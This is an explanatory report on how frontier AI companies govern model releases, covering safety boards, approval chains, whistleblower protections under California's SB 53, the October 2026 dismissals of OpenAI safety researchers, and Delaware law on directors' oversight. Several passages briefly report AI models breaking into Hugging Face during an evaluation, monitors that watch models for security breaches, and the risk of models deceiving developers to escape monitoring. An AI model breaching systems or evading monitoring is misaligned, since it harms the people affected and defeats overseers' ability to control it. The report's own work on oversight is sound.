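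The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement all reported to Jain. Both accounts have different people responsible for different risks, but they disagree on whether those people still form a team.

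Formally, the advisory group still recommends and the chief executive still decides, but the change may affect what evidence reaches them. Chen has a reasonable case, since safety staff who work alongside researchers should learn about a dangerous capability sooner than staff who don't see the model until it is finished. The drawback is that one executive is now responsible for both the research and the people who may have to report that its results are unsafe to release.

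Two facts would help show which effect is stronger: who can edit a Capabilities Report before the advisory group sees it, and whether Glaese sits on that group. If she does, she would help judge evidence from her own teams. The framework does not specify who can edit the report, and it does not list the group's members.

### Is the May 2026 framework weaker?

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Not For Private Gain calls it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and lists four commitments that the newer policy lacks. A comparison of the two texts confirms all four points, though some of the differences are smaller than the list suggests.

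| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Is the newer text weaker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development of a Critical model | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | No equivalent rule | Yes |
| Outside testing | OpenAI "will" use it, if it judges this warranted and feasible | OpenAI "may" seek outside input | Slightly |
| Safety Advisory Group | Judges thresholds and safeguards | Makes recommendations that inform the decision | Yes, but the text refers readers to Appendix B |
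| Use inside the company | Covers significant internal agents and models near Critical | Covers mainly external deployment | Yes |

The most important difference concerns halting development. The newer framework's top tier for cyberattacks is worded almost identically to the older one's Critical threshold, but reaching it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop work. The company may approve "continued development and internal use" where the remaining risk is acceptable. This implies that it should withhold approval where the risk is not acceptable, but that is much easier to argue around than a stated duty to halt would be.

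Critics read too much into the verbs in OpenAI's older and newer frameworks when it comes to outside testing. The older framework uses "will", but only for releases that OpenAI itself has decided deserve deeper testing. A company could therefore avoid outside testers under either framework.

In other respects the newer framework is broader. It covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage, a far lower threshold than the older framework's thousands of casualties. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI excluded from the Preparedness Framework in 2025. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish its reasons within 30 days of a change. The Irish board, which is not part of the older chain, also oversees these risks for EU purposes.

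On who decides on a release, the newer text refers readers back to Appendix B for "deployment governance", and Appendix B still gives the decision to the chief executive. OpenAI (2026) said when it published the newer text that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so the new framework supplements the older one. OpenAI's firmest promises are in the older framework, but the penalties it faces under California law are for failing to comply with the newer one, according to Not For Private Gain.

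### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic gives one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, much of the work that OpenAI gives to a group. The officer oversees Anthropic's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026, less than five months after version 3.0, so anyone checking a particular release needs the version in force on the release date.

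Under the 2025 versions, staff reported on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the officer and the chief executive decided together whether the safeguards were good enough. If they chose to go ahead, they first shared the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the policy did not require either body's consent. On paper, the officer had more power than OpenAI's advisory group has, because he shared in the decision. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who took on the role in October 2024, was also the company's chief science officer, which raises much the same question as Glaese's double job at OpenAI.

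Anthropic now writes Risk Reports, which assess both a model's overall risk and its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what other companies' models already make possible. Under the 2026 rewrite, the board and the trust must both approve a decision to proceed if it rests partly on marginal risk, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Outside this situation, the trust usually has no say over individual models. OpenAI has no such approval requirement for a similar step, relaxing its safeguards because a rival has done so.

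GovAI presents this approval as an extra commitment for special cases, which suggests that management still makes ordinary decisions alone. Management may also influence which cases count as special. The company could argue in a Risk Report that a model is safe enough in absolute terms, and then it would not need to ask the trustees. The policy provides for outside review of Risk Reports, and a good reviewer might notice an argument designed to avoid asking them.

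The trust's power to approve a risky release also lasts only as long as Anthropic keeps that clause in its policy, which the company described as a "voluntary framework" when it announced the rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The trust's power to elect directors is more secure because it is in the company's charter.

### From a duty to pause to a choice

Before 2026, Anthropic's policy contained what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes as a binary trigger. If a model crossed a set threshold and Anthropic could not be sure it was safe, the company had to halt its training. The rewritten policy replaced that pledge with more flexible responses.

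The same people seem to be able to pause work as before. A chief executive can always stop a training run, and a board can always order the chief executive to do so. But persuading a reluctant chief executive to pause is now harder. In 2025, a Responsible Scaling Officer could point to the policy and say that the company had promised to stop. Now the officer has to argue for a pause on its merits, and colleagues will point out that competitors are still training.

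Anthropic's reasons deserve some weight. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and a pause by the most careful company could hand the lead to a less careful one. Flexible rules also let a company respond to dangers that its thresholds don't cover. A board member compared the old approach to "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But Odysseus did that because he expected to lose his judgement when he heard the Sirens, and commercial pressure could similarly impair the judgement of a company's leaders.

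The new Risk Reports may partly make up for the loss. GovAI notes that Anthropic can use them to say it considers the whole industry's risk unacceptably high, even if it decides not to pause. That would give outsiders a warning they might not otherwise have had.

### Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind relies on councils, and the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework mentions the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. When tests suggest that a model is close to a dangerous level of capability, "appropriate" bodies such as these review and approve the company's response plan. Before general release, the responsible body must also accept a safety case, a written argument that the risk is low enough.

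Unlike OpenAI's advisory group, these councils have an approval right, but they belong to management. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, has led the AGI Safety Council, and Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, has co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. The framework gives no role to the directors of Alphabet, Google's parent company. It also doesn't specify which council handles a given model, so a journalist who hears that "the council approved it" would need to ask which one.

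Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework, also from February 2025, is plainer about who decides. Staff assess the model and recommend whether to deploy it. The executive officers in charge of the company's AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision. A delegate could be several levels below the chief executive.

Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 gives the release decision to "a leadership team". Research and product teams assess the remaining risk, with help from other reviewers as needed. The leadership team can then approve the release, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework doesn't identify the team's members, so outsiders can't tell which executives decide.

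xAI's Risk Management Framework of August 2025 provides for "risk owners", people responsible for particular risks. It does not appear to name anyone who approves a release. The decision presumably rests with Elon Musk or someone he trusts with it, as it would at any company without a written rule.

All four texts date from 2025, and the companies can replace them at any time. A check on a later release should start with the framework that was on the company's website when the release came out.

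Meta also has an Oversight Board. It rules on content, such as whether Meta was right to remove a post from Facebook or Instagram, but is easily mistaken for a safety board. Meta has promised to carry out its rulings on individual posts unless doing so would break the law, while the board's broader policy recommendations are only advice. The board could review a faked video made with an AI model once somebody had posted it, but it could not review the decision to release the model.

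### Models that stay inside the company

An approval chain tied to public release may not start until the model has been in use inside the company for months. Suppose a company's engineers start using a new model on 10 March, staff finish the Capabilities Report on 1 June, and the public gets access on 20 June. The model has been in internal use for 83 days by the time the advisory group reads the report, and for 102 days by the release date. A committee that reviews only the launch, however carefully, has had no influence on that use.

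Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Most of them worked at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They argue that companies have a growing incentive to keep their best models to themselves, because a model that can do AI research helps its owner pull further ahead. Some models might then never be released to the public, so a review tied to release would never happen.

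The same report describes the governance of internal deployment as apparently "absent". That was too strong even in 2025, at least as a description of companies' written policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews to some large-scale internal uses. But coverage is patchy, as OpenAI's requirements show.

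| Capability | Required at High | Required at Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Cybersecurity | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | The same |
| AI self-improvement | Security controls | The same |

For internal use of a model at the High level, only the cybersecurity row requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model's pursuit of unintended goals. A High model that speeds up AI research needs only security controls for internal use, even though a company would use such a model mostly internally. The framework partly addresses this gap by listing a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response when a High model can also act alone for long periods.

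Even the strict-looking rule for Critical models depends on people inside the company, because the advisory group has to find that a model has reached the threshold and leadership has to act on the finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026 that its Astra model was the first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains why the company had already slowed some of its training. It describes what "we" paused without mentioning the advisory group or the board committee, so an outsider can't tell who made the decision.

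Gathering evidence can also be dangerous. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were undergoing an evaluation, which is supposed to come before any decision. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Employees gave that advice during testing, when Appendix B assigns no decision to the board committee.

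Since then, OpenAI has given its staff a faster way to stop work. Automated monitors watch its more capable models during training and evaluations that involve tools. If they detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The default here is to stop when in doubt, whereas in the release chain a model goes through if a committee has doubts but doesn't raise them. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what it monitors, which gives managers a continuing reason to want less monitoring.

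In November 2026 OpenAI added that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves from there to the public. In principle this closes much of the gap, because engineers should no longer be able to adopt a new model before anyone has reviewed it. But OpenAI doesn't name the person who approves each move. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. If "may" leaves the choice to management, the committee could still learn about an internal model only after hundreds of engineers depend on it.

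### The chains compared

In the table below, "none named" means the framework gives nobody a specific right to reverse a release. The company's board could still order the chief executive to reverse one, as any board can. The entries for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI are based on their 2025 frameworks.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who may reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
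| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or designee | The board; the Safety and Security Committee can also require a halt |
| Anthropic | Staff who report on capabilities and safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer under the 2025 rules; since 2026 the board and the trust must also approve if the case rests partly on marginal risk | None named |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the safety case | A management council | None named |
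| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executive officers or their delegates | None named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | A "leadership team" of unnamed members | None named |
| xAI | None named, though "risk owners" handle particular risks | None named | None named |

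## Finding out what safety staff can do when they disagree

Safety staff at AI developers can test a model, advise against releasing it and take their concerns to someone more senior, but hardly any of them can stop the release. The main exception is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who shared in the decision under the 2025 rules. OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a veto is a rule that staff should pause training or an evaluation when a monitor raises an alarm, but it doesn't cover launches. Everyone else has to persuade an executive, a council or a director. How well this works matters to a safety board because it gets most of its facts from these employees.

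### Seven routes for an objection

Suppose a tester at OpenAI in California thinks a model is unsafe, but her team's report has not changed the launch plan. In the table, "state law" means California's whistleblower protections.

| Route | Who receives the concern | Must they answer her? | What protects her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Her own manager | OpenAI expects managers to pass concerns on promptly, but sets no deadline | Company policy; state law for some concerns |
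| Internal review body | Safety Advisory Group | No published duty | Company policy; state law if the recipient has authority to investigate or correct the problem |
| Board committee | Safety and Security Committee | No published duty | Company policy; state law less clearly, because the committee belongs to the Foundation |
| Confidential channel | OpenAI's Compliance team | Yes, with monthly updates if state law covers her job | Anonymity; company policy; state law for some concerns |
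| Regulator | California's Attorney General or a federal agency | No | State law, at its clearest; company policy |
| Press | A journalist | No | Very little in the United States |
| Resignation | Her manager, and the public if she speaks out | No | Her confidentiality duties continue, so she can still get into trouble |

Nobody in the second column has to hold back the release while considering what she has told them.

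### How OpenAI handles a safety concern

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (12 January 2026) separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". If the tester reports misconduct, such as fraud, OpenAI aims to acknowledge her report within two business days, investigate it, and update her within 30 days. If she reports a safety concern, the Compliance team discusses it with experts. They may conclude that the right people are already dealing with it, or they may pass it to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI states that this process is not a formal investigation, and the policy sets no separate deadline for it.

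The review checks that the right people are making the decision with enough information. The tester could therefore be right about the danger and still learn only that the chief executive knew about it and went ahead. OpenAI has a reasonable case for this design, because a compliance officer is in no position to overrule specialists on a technical question. But the design also means that a team within management decides whether a formal concern reaches the board committee.

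The tester may do better to classify her concern as misconduct if she can. Intentional violations of OpenAI's safety policies count as misconduct, so a claim that somebody knowingly skipped a required test should get the deadlines and the investigation, while a claim that the required tests are too weak would not.

OpenAI forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone, against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. But staff may not be able to enforce this promise in court. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI, points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they explicitly grant them and the employment contract doesn't disclaim them. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work "at will", which means the company can ordinarily dismiss them without giving a reason.

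AIWI also cites research finding that people who reported internally bring over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. If nearly everyone tells a manager first, internal reporters would bring most of the cases even if going to a regulator were just as risky, so the figure doesn't prove that internal reporting is riskier.

### Channels at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

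Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* page lists three channels: an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous line for reporting possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. The anonymous line is the most relevant to a disputed release. However, the policy no longer firmly requires Anthropic to pause, so an employee who thinks it should may have no breach to report.

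Anthropic had no public whistleblower policy in November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). That has apparently changed. Drew's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* describes OpenAI's latest update as following similar steps by Anthropic.

The same comparison by the Future of Life Institute found that Google DeepMind had not published a policy of its own and relied on Google's Code of Conduct. Under that code, Google employees can go to their manager, human resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team, a helpline or a government agency. If the concern is misconduct by the chief executive or another top executive, they can also mail a letter to the audit committee of Alphabet's board. Contractors, temporary staff and interns can use the helpline too, and Alphabet accepts anonymous reports.

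These channels are for reporting misconduct, which doesn't include sincere disagreement about test results. A Google DeepMind researcher would probably do better to raise such a disagreement with the company's Launch Review forum, which, according to Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026), approves model releases.

### What California's SB 53 protects

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) added whistleblower protections to the state's Labor Code. Its strongest protection is for "covered employees", who are responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe.

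Under the text that FindLaw publishes, a developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for reporting either of two things:

- a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law
- a violation of the Act itself, such as failing to follow the company's published safety framework

She needs "reasonable cause to believe" that she is right, which is less than proof. She also has to tell someone on the law's list: the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Journalists and outside safety researchers are not on the list.

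LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, a legal analysis, finds gaps in who is protected and what they can report. "Covered employee" could mean either most people whose work involves safety or only a small team. An older section of the code protects other employees if they report a breach of the law, but not if they report a lawful danger. Contractors have neither protection. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors, whom developers often hire to attack models in search of weaknesses, but the California Legislature removed them.

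The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow. It requires a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through one of a few listed paths. Cyberattacks count only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. A tester's fear that criminals will direct a model to attack a hospital network would therefore not qualify, however many patients were at risk, unless the company had also broken its own framework.

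Large developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue, must also set up an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the employee who made a report each month, and share reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with anyone accused in the report. This could help a safety board because directors would see concerns without management choosing which ones to pass on. At OpenAI, Zico Kolter should see these reports, since he receives what the PBC's directors regularly receive.

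The schedule is too slow for a disputed launch, though. Suppose a tester reports a danger on 1 May, the model goes on sale on 11 May, and the directors had their quarterly briefing in April. Her first update is due around the end of May. The developer could legally wait until 30 September, 142 days after the launch, to tell the directors about her report.

The law helps an employee who has faced retaliation more than one who is trying to stop a release. If she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would frighten colleagues into silence. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, according to LawAI, so the threat of a lawsuit is the main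 deterrent.

### Federal and European protection

Drew notes that federal rules already forbid companies to punish employees for reporting wrongdoing. These rules help if the wrongdoing falls within an agency's jurisdiction. For instance, an employee could tell the Securities and Exchange Commission that her company had misled investors about its safety tests. But LawAI finds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risk, so she might struggle to find an agency that would act on a warning about a lawful release.

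European law protects more people. The EU's whistleblower directive covers contractors, job applicants and former employees as well as current staff, as OpenAI acknowledges in an appendix to its policy. It applies to reports of breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act has its own provision for whistleblowers, according to Drew.

It can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only if she has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or if reporting to an authority would probably lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. SB 53 has no equivalent, so an OpenAI employee who talks to a journalist may be safer in Dublin than in San Francisco.

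### The 2024 dispute over leaving OpenAI

OpenAI's current policy grew out of a public row over its exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported on these agreements, which contained non-disparagement terms (promises not to criticise a former employer) and clauses that put departing employees' equity at risk. The following month, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reported that OpenAI had said it was removing some of the more onerous language.

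In June a group of current and former employees published a letter asking for the right to warn the public about AI risks. They wrote that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not be enough to overcome the companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight, according to CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. OpenAI replied by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its new Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). That committee is part of OpenAI's board, and the employees had just said that such bodies were insufficient.

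In July whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI's agreements also kept staff from talking freely to regulators. OpenAI denied this in a statement quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, saying that its policy protected such disclosures and that it had removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. It published its whistleblower policy that October and revised it in January 2026.

OpenAI now promises staff in writing that they may go to a government agency without telling the company first. If OpenAI has done what it said, departing staff no longer have to promise not to criticize it. When it published the revised policy, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that current and former employees must still keep trade secrets confidential, except in legally protected disclosures. This limits what a safety researcher can tell the public, because the details that would make a warning convincing are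 often trade secrets.

### The dismissals of October 2026

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, during its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

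All three had pressed for AI models to remain "monitorable". Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, and researchers read it to catch misbehaviour. Korbak and Balesni had warned colleagues about new designs that would leave humans less of this reasoning to read.

The fullest account of the dismissals is a *Wall Street Journal* reconstruction, which Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source, and its security investigators asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. They found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, to disappear. A week later OpenAI called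 the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of the leak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to preserve monitorability, and to set clear rules for working with outside experts. The middle column below lists the reasons they say OpenAI gave them.

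| Person | Reason given, by their account | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job; he believes his warnings about monitorability were the real reason |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking | He never shared company secrets, and OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt |
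| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had access for recruiting and had asked OpenAI to remove it; she opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it within minutes |

OpenAI's public explanation is much less specific. In a statement of 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that the decision was unrelated to raising safety concerns. They gave no details, saying that employment matters are private. A spokeswoman told the *Journal* that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself,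 which makes the reason Wang reports harder to understand.

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, and Korbak confirms that he used Signal with Greenblatt. The claims that someone leaked secrets and that OpenAI had another motive remain allegations. The three say they never received a written explanation.

OpenAI's January policy lists the unauthorised use of "alternative communication channels" as misconduct. The researchers answer that OpenAI was still writing its procedures for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it, and Korbak calls disappearing messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley. It would help to know whether OpenAI has ignored other employees who used Signal for work, because that would make the researchers' claim of a pretext more plausible. The messages might have shown what the three shared, but the ones set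 to disappear are presumably gone.

SB 53 would probably not protect the researchers' conversations with METR or Greenblatt, because neither is on the law's list of recipients. It is more likely to protect their warnings inside OpenAI, if those concerned a danger serious enough to qualify. If a court found that those warnings had contributed to the dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have dismissed the researchers anyway, and to produce the evidence it has so far kept private.

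The board's safety committee does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. It may have replied privately or asked to see the investigation's findings. The public replies came from OpenAI's management, which had carried out the dismissals. Management said it agreed with the letter on monitorability and was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He is an interested party, and nobody has published a survey of the staff. But the dismissals could have this effect even if they were justified. Employees who don't know which rule the three broke can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so their safest course is to say less, which would leave the committee less informed.

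OpenAI's policy names the Global Security Investigations team as one of the places employees can report misconduct. This appears to be the same team that questioned the three researchers about their phones during the investigation, so an employee with a complaint might now prefer the anonymous line.

### What a resignation shows

A resignation in protest shows that a safety researcher disagreed with something, but not what powers he lacked. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on long-term AI risks, left in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He also complained that his team had struggled to get computing power, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). His remarks are good evidence of a dispute over priorities and resources. The ones Axios quotes don't mention an attempt to stop a particular release,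 so they don't show what would have happened if he had tried.

Other departures have little to do with safety disputes. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela stopped leading OpenAI's Preparedness team in 2025 and became what he called "an intern" on a healthcare team because he missed hands-on work. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* describes his move as one of a series of departures by safety leaders. The pattern may be worrying, since frequent changes of leadership can weaken a team, but Candela announced no disagreement, and a count of departures would not distinguish his case from Leike's.

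Staff may even resign because of something at another company. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about AI's dangers. He told the *Journal* that METR's report on OpenAI's agents had been a turning point for him. His resignation is therefore better evidence of his view of the whole industry than of whether Anthropic's trust works.

We can learn more about a safety board from a resignation if the person names the decision they opposed, whom they told, and what answer they received. Silence from departing staff is harder to interpret, particularly at OpenAI before the 2024 changes, when they could have lost money if they criticised the company.

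## Asking who can enforce or overrule a safety board

If OpenAI's management ignored an order from the safety committee, only the OpenAI Foundation and the attorneys general of California and Delaware would have an obvious right to sue. At Anthropic, the trust could sue to defend its right to elect directors, and investors with enough shares could sue the directors for neglecting their duties. A member of the public usually could not bring any of these suits, even if a model put her in danger. Legal rights also may not decide the outcome. OpenAI's board lawfully dismissed its chief executive in November 2023, but he returned five days later.

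### How closely courts examine directors' decisions

Delaware courts rarely second-guess how a board uses its power under section 141 to manage the company. They apply the business judgment rule, a presumption that directors made an informed decision in good faith. To overcome that presumption, a plaintiff has to show a problem such as a conflict of interest or a failure to look at the evidence, not just that releasing a model was unwise.

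A public benefit corporation's duty to balance different interests, set out in section 362, adds little that a plaintiff could use. Section 365 treats a director as having met the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested, and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Directors who read a worrying test report, discuss it for an afternoon and approve the release would probably meet this standard, since some sensible people would agree with them. Owning the company's shares does not by itself make a director "interested" for this purpose.

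The same deference protects directors who block a release. If Anthropic's board held back a profitable model after weighing the evidence, an investor who lost money would find it very hard to win a lawsuit. The law therefore hardly ever forces a board to act cautiously, though it leaves the board free to do so.

### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can be liable for failing to oversee their company. The duty goes back to *In re Caremark*, a 1996 decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery about a health-care company that had paid about $250 million over illegal payments to doctors. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them. Only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would make them liable, and he thought such a claim might be the hardest in corporation law to win. Delaware's Supreme Court later confirmed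 that directors can breach the duty by setting up no reporting system at all, or by setting one up and knowingly ignoring the information it produces.

In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed such a claim to survive a motion to dismiss. Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. A stockholder alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of the subject, and no rule requiring managers to report problems. Managers had received repeated positive tests for listeria, but the board's minutes recorded no discussion of them. Blue Bell answered that it had followed food regulations and undergone inspections, but the court said this did not show that the directors themselves were monitoring a risk so central to the business.

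An AI developer's directors should probably take *Marchand* seriously, because dangerous model behaviour seems as central a risk to their business as listeria is to an ice cream maker's. But Delaware's courts have applied the duty more readily to breaches of law than to ordinary business risks. A plaintiff would have a better case against directors who ignored signs that the company was breaking a safety statute than against directors who approved a lawful but reckless launch.

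*Marchand* gives a company a good reason to create a safety committee, put safety on its agenda and keep minutes, but no reason to give the committee a veto. A committee that hears a quarterly presentation and asks a few questions may be enough to defeat a claim that nobody was overseeing safety. But if the committee receives a clear warning and does nothing, its minutes become evidence that the directors knew of the risk. A company that creates a safety committee may therefore want legal protection as well as safety.

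The remedy also comes late. Boeing's directors faced a claim of this kind after two crashes of its 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. They settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which went to Boeing because stockholders bring such cases on the company's behalf. A possible settlement years later may make directors more careful, but it won't stop a release planned for next week.

### Who may sue the directors

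Under Section 367, only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue over the balancing duty. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

When OpenAI restructured in 2025, the Foundation's stake of about 26% was worth $130 billion, according to CalMatters, which puts the whole company at $500 billion. At that valuation, shareholders would need $10 billion in shares to meet the 2% threshold for suing. At Anthropic, the threshold is $2 million, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price of $111.50. If OpenAI lists its shares as planned, its threshold will also fall to $2 million, and many pension funds that could never have sued alone will be able to.

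Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect most of the company's directors, but it may not qualify to sue them for failing to balance profit with the public interest, because its single share is worth almost nothing. An investment fund with 18,000 ordinary shares has a better claim to sue.

Members of the public have no claim under these sections. Under Section 365, directors owe no duty to a person merely because she has an interest in the company's public benefit or because its conduct affects her. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, but that doesn't entitle members of the public to sue its directors. Legislators had a reason for this rule, because if everyone affected could sue, a company would face lawsuits both from people who wanted a model held back and from people who wanted it released.

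People already hurt by a product can sue the company. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a California man brings claims for a defective product, failure to warn, negligence and unfair business practices. According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, people have filed more than 30 lawsuits over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. A large award could make OpenAI more careful. But plaintiffs have to show how the product harmed them, and winning wouldn't give them a say in whether the safety committee halts the next model.

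Some campaigners want a court to intervene before harm occurs. In November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to make them pause AI development, according to *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a summary of American press reports in the Russian trade publication Sostav. The plaintiffs will probably have to convince a judge early on that they are entitled to bring the case. If they succeed, outsiders will have a much more direct way to intervene than going through a company's board.

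### If management ignored a halt

Suppose OpenAI's safety committee orders a halt and the company releases the model anyway. The committee is part of the Foundation and not a separate legal person, so it probably can't sue in its own name. The Foundation can sue because it is a party to the agreements that support the committee's power, but its board would ordinarily have to authorize the case.

A majority of that board is six of eleven directors. Even if Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano both voted to sue, they would need votes from four of the other nine, who also direct the company the Foundation would be suing. The Foundation could instead replace the company's directors, which would be quicker than a lawsuit, but the same people would have to vote for that. A director with a conflict might step aside, which would lower the number of votes needed. The unpublished written consent might also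 let the committee hire its own lawyers.

The attorneys general don't need any of those votes. California's attorney general is a party to the memorandum and could ask a court to make OpenAI respect the committee's authority to halt releases. It would be much harder to win a case over the committee's failure to act, because OpenAI agreed only that the committee has this power, and judges are reluctant to tell a body how to exercise its discretion.

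At Anthropic, the trust's legal position is simpler but less useful in a dispute about a single model. If the company refused to recognise a director the trust had elected, the trust could ask the Court of Chancery to decide who holds the seat under Section 225 of the Delaware statute. The court handles such disputes quickly. The trust has no comparable case if management releases a model the trust dislikes, unless management also skipped an approval that a binding document requires.

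### What an attorney general can do with a charity

A charity has no owners to watch over its directors, so the state's attorney general oversees them on the public's behalf. The attorney general can demand records, sue to recover misused assets, and ask a court to remove directors who have betrayed the charity's purpose. In the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*, a coalition asked California's attorney general to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, which it called a duty under both common law and state statute.

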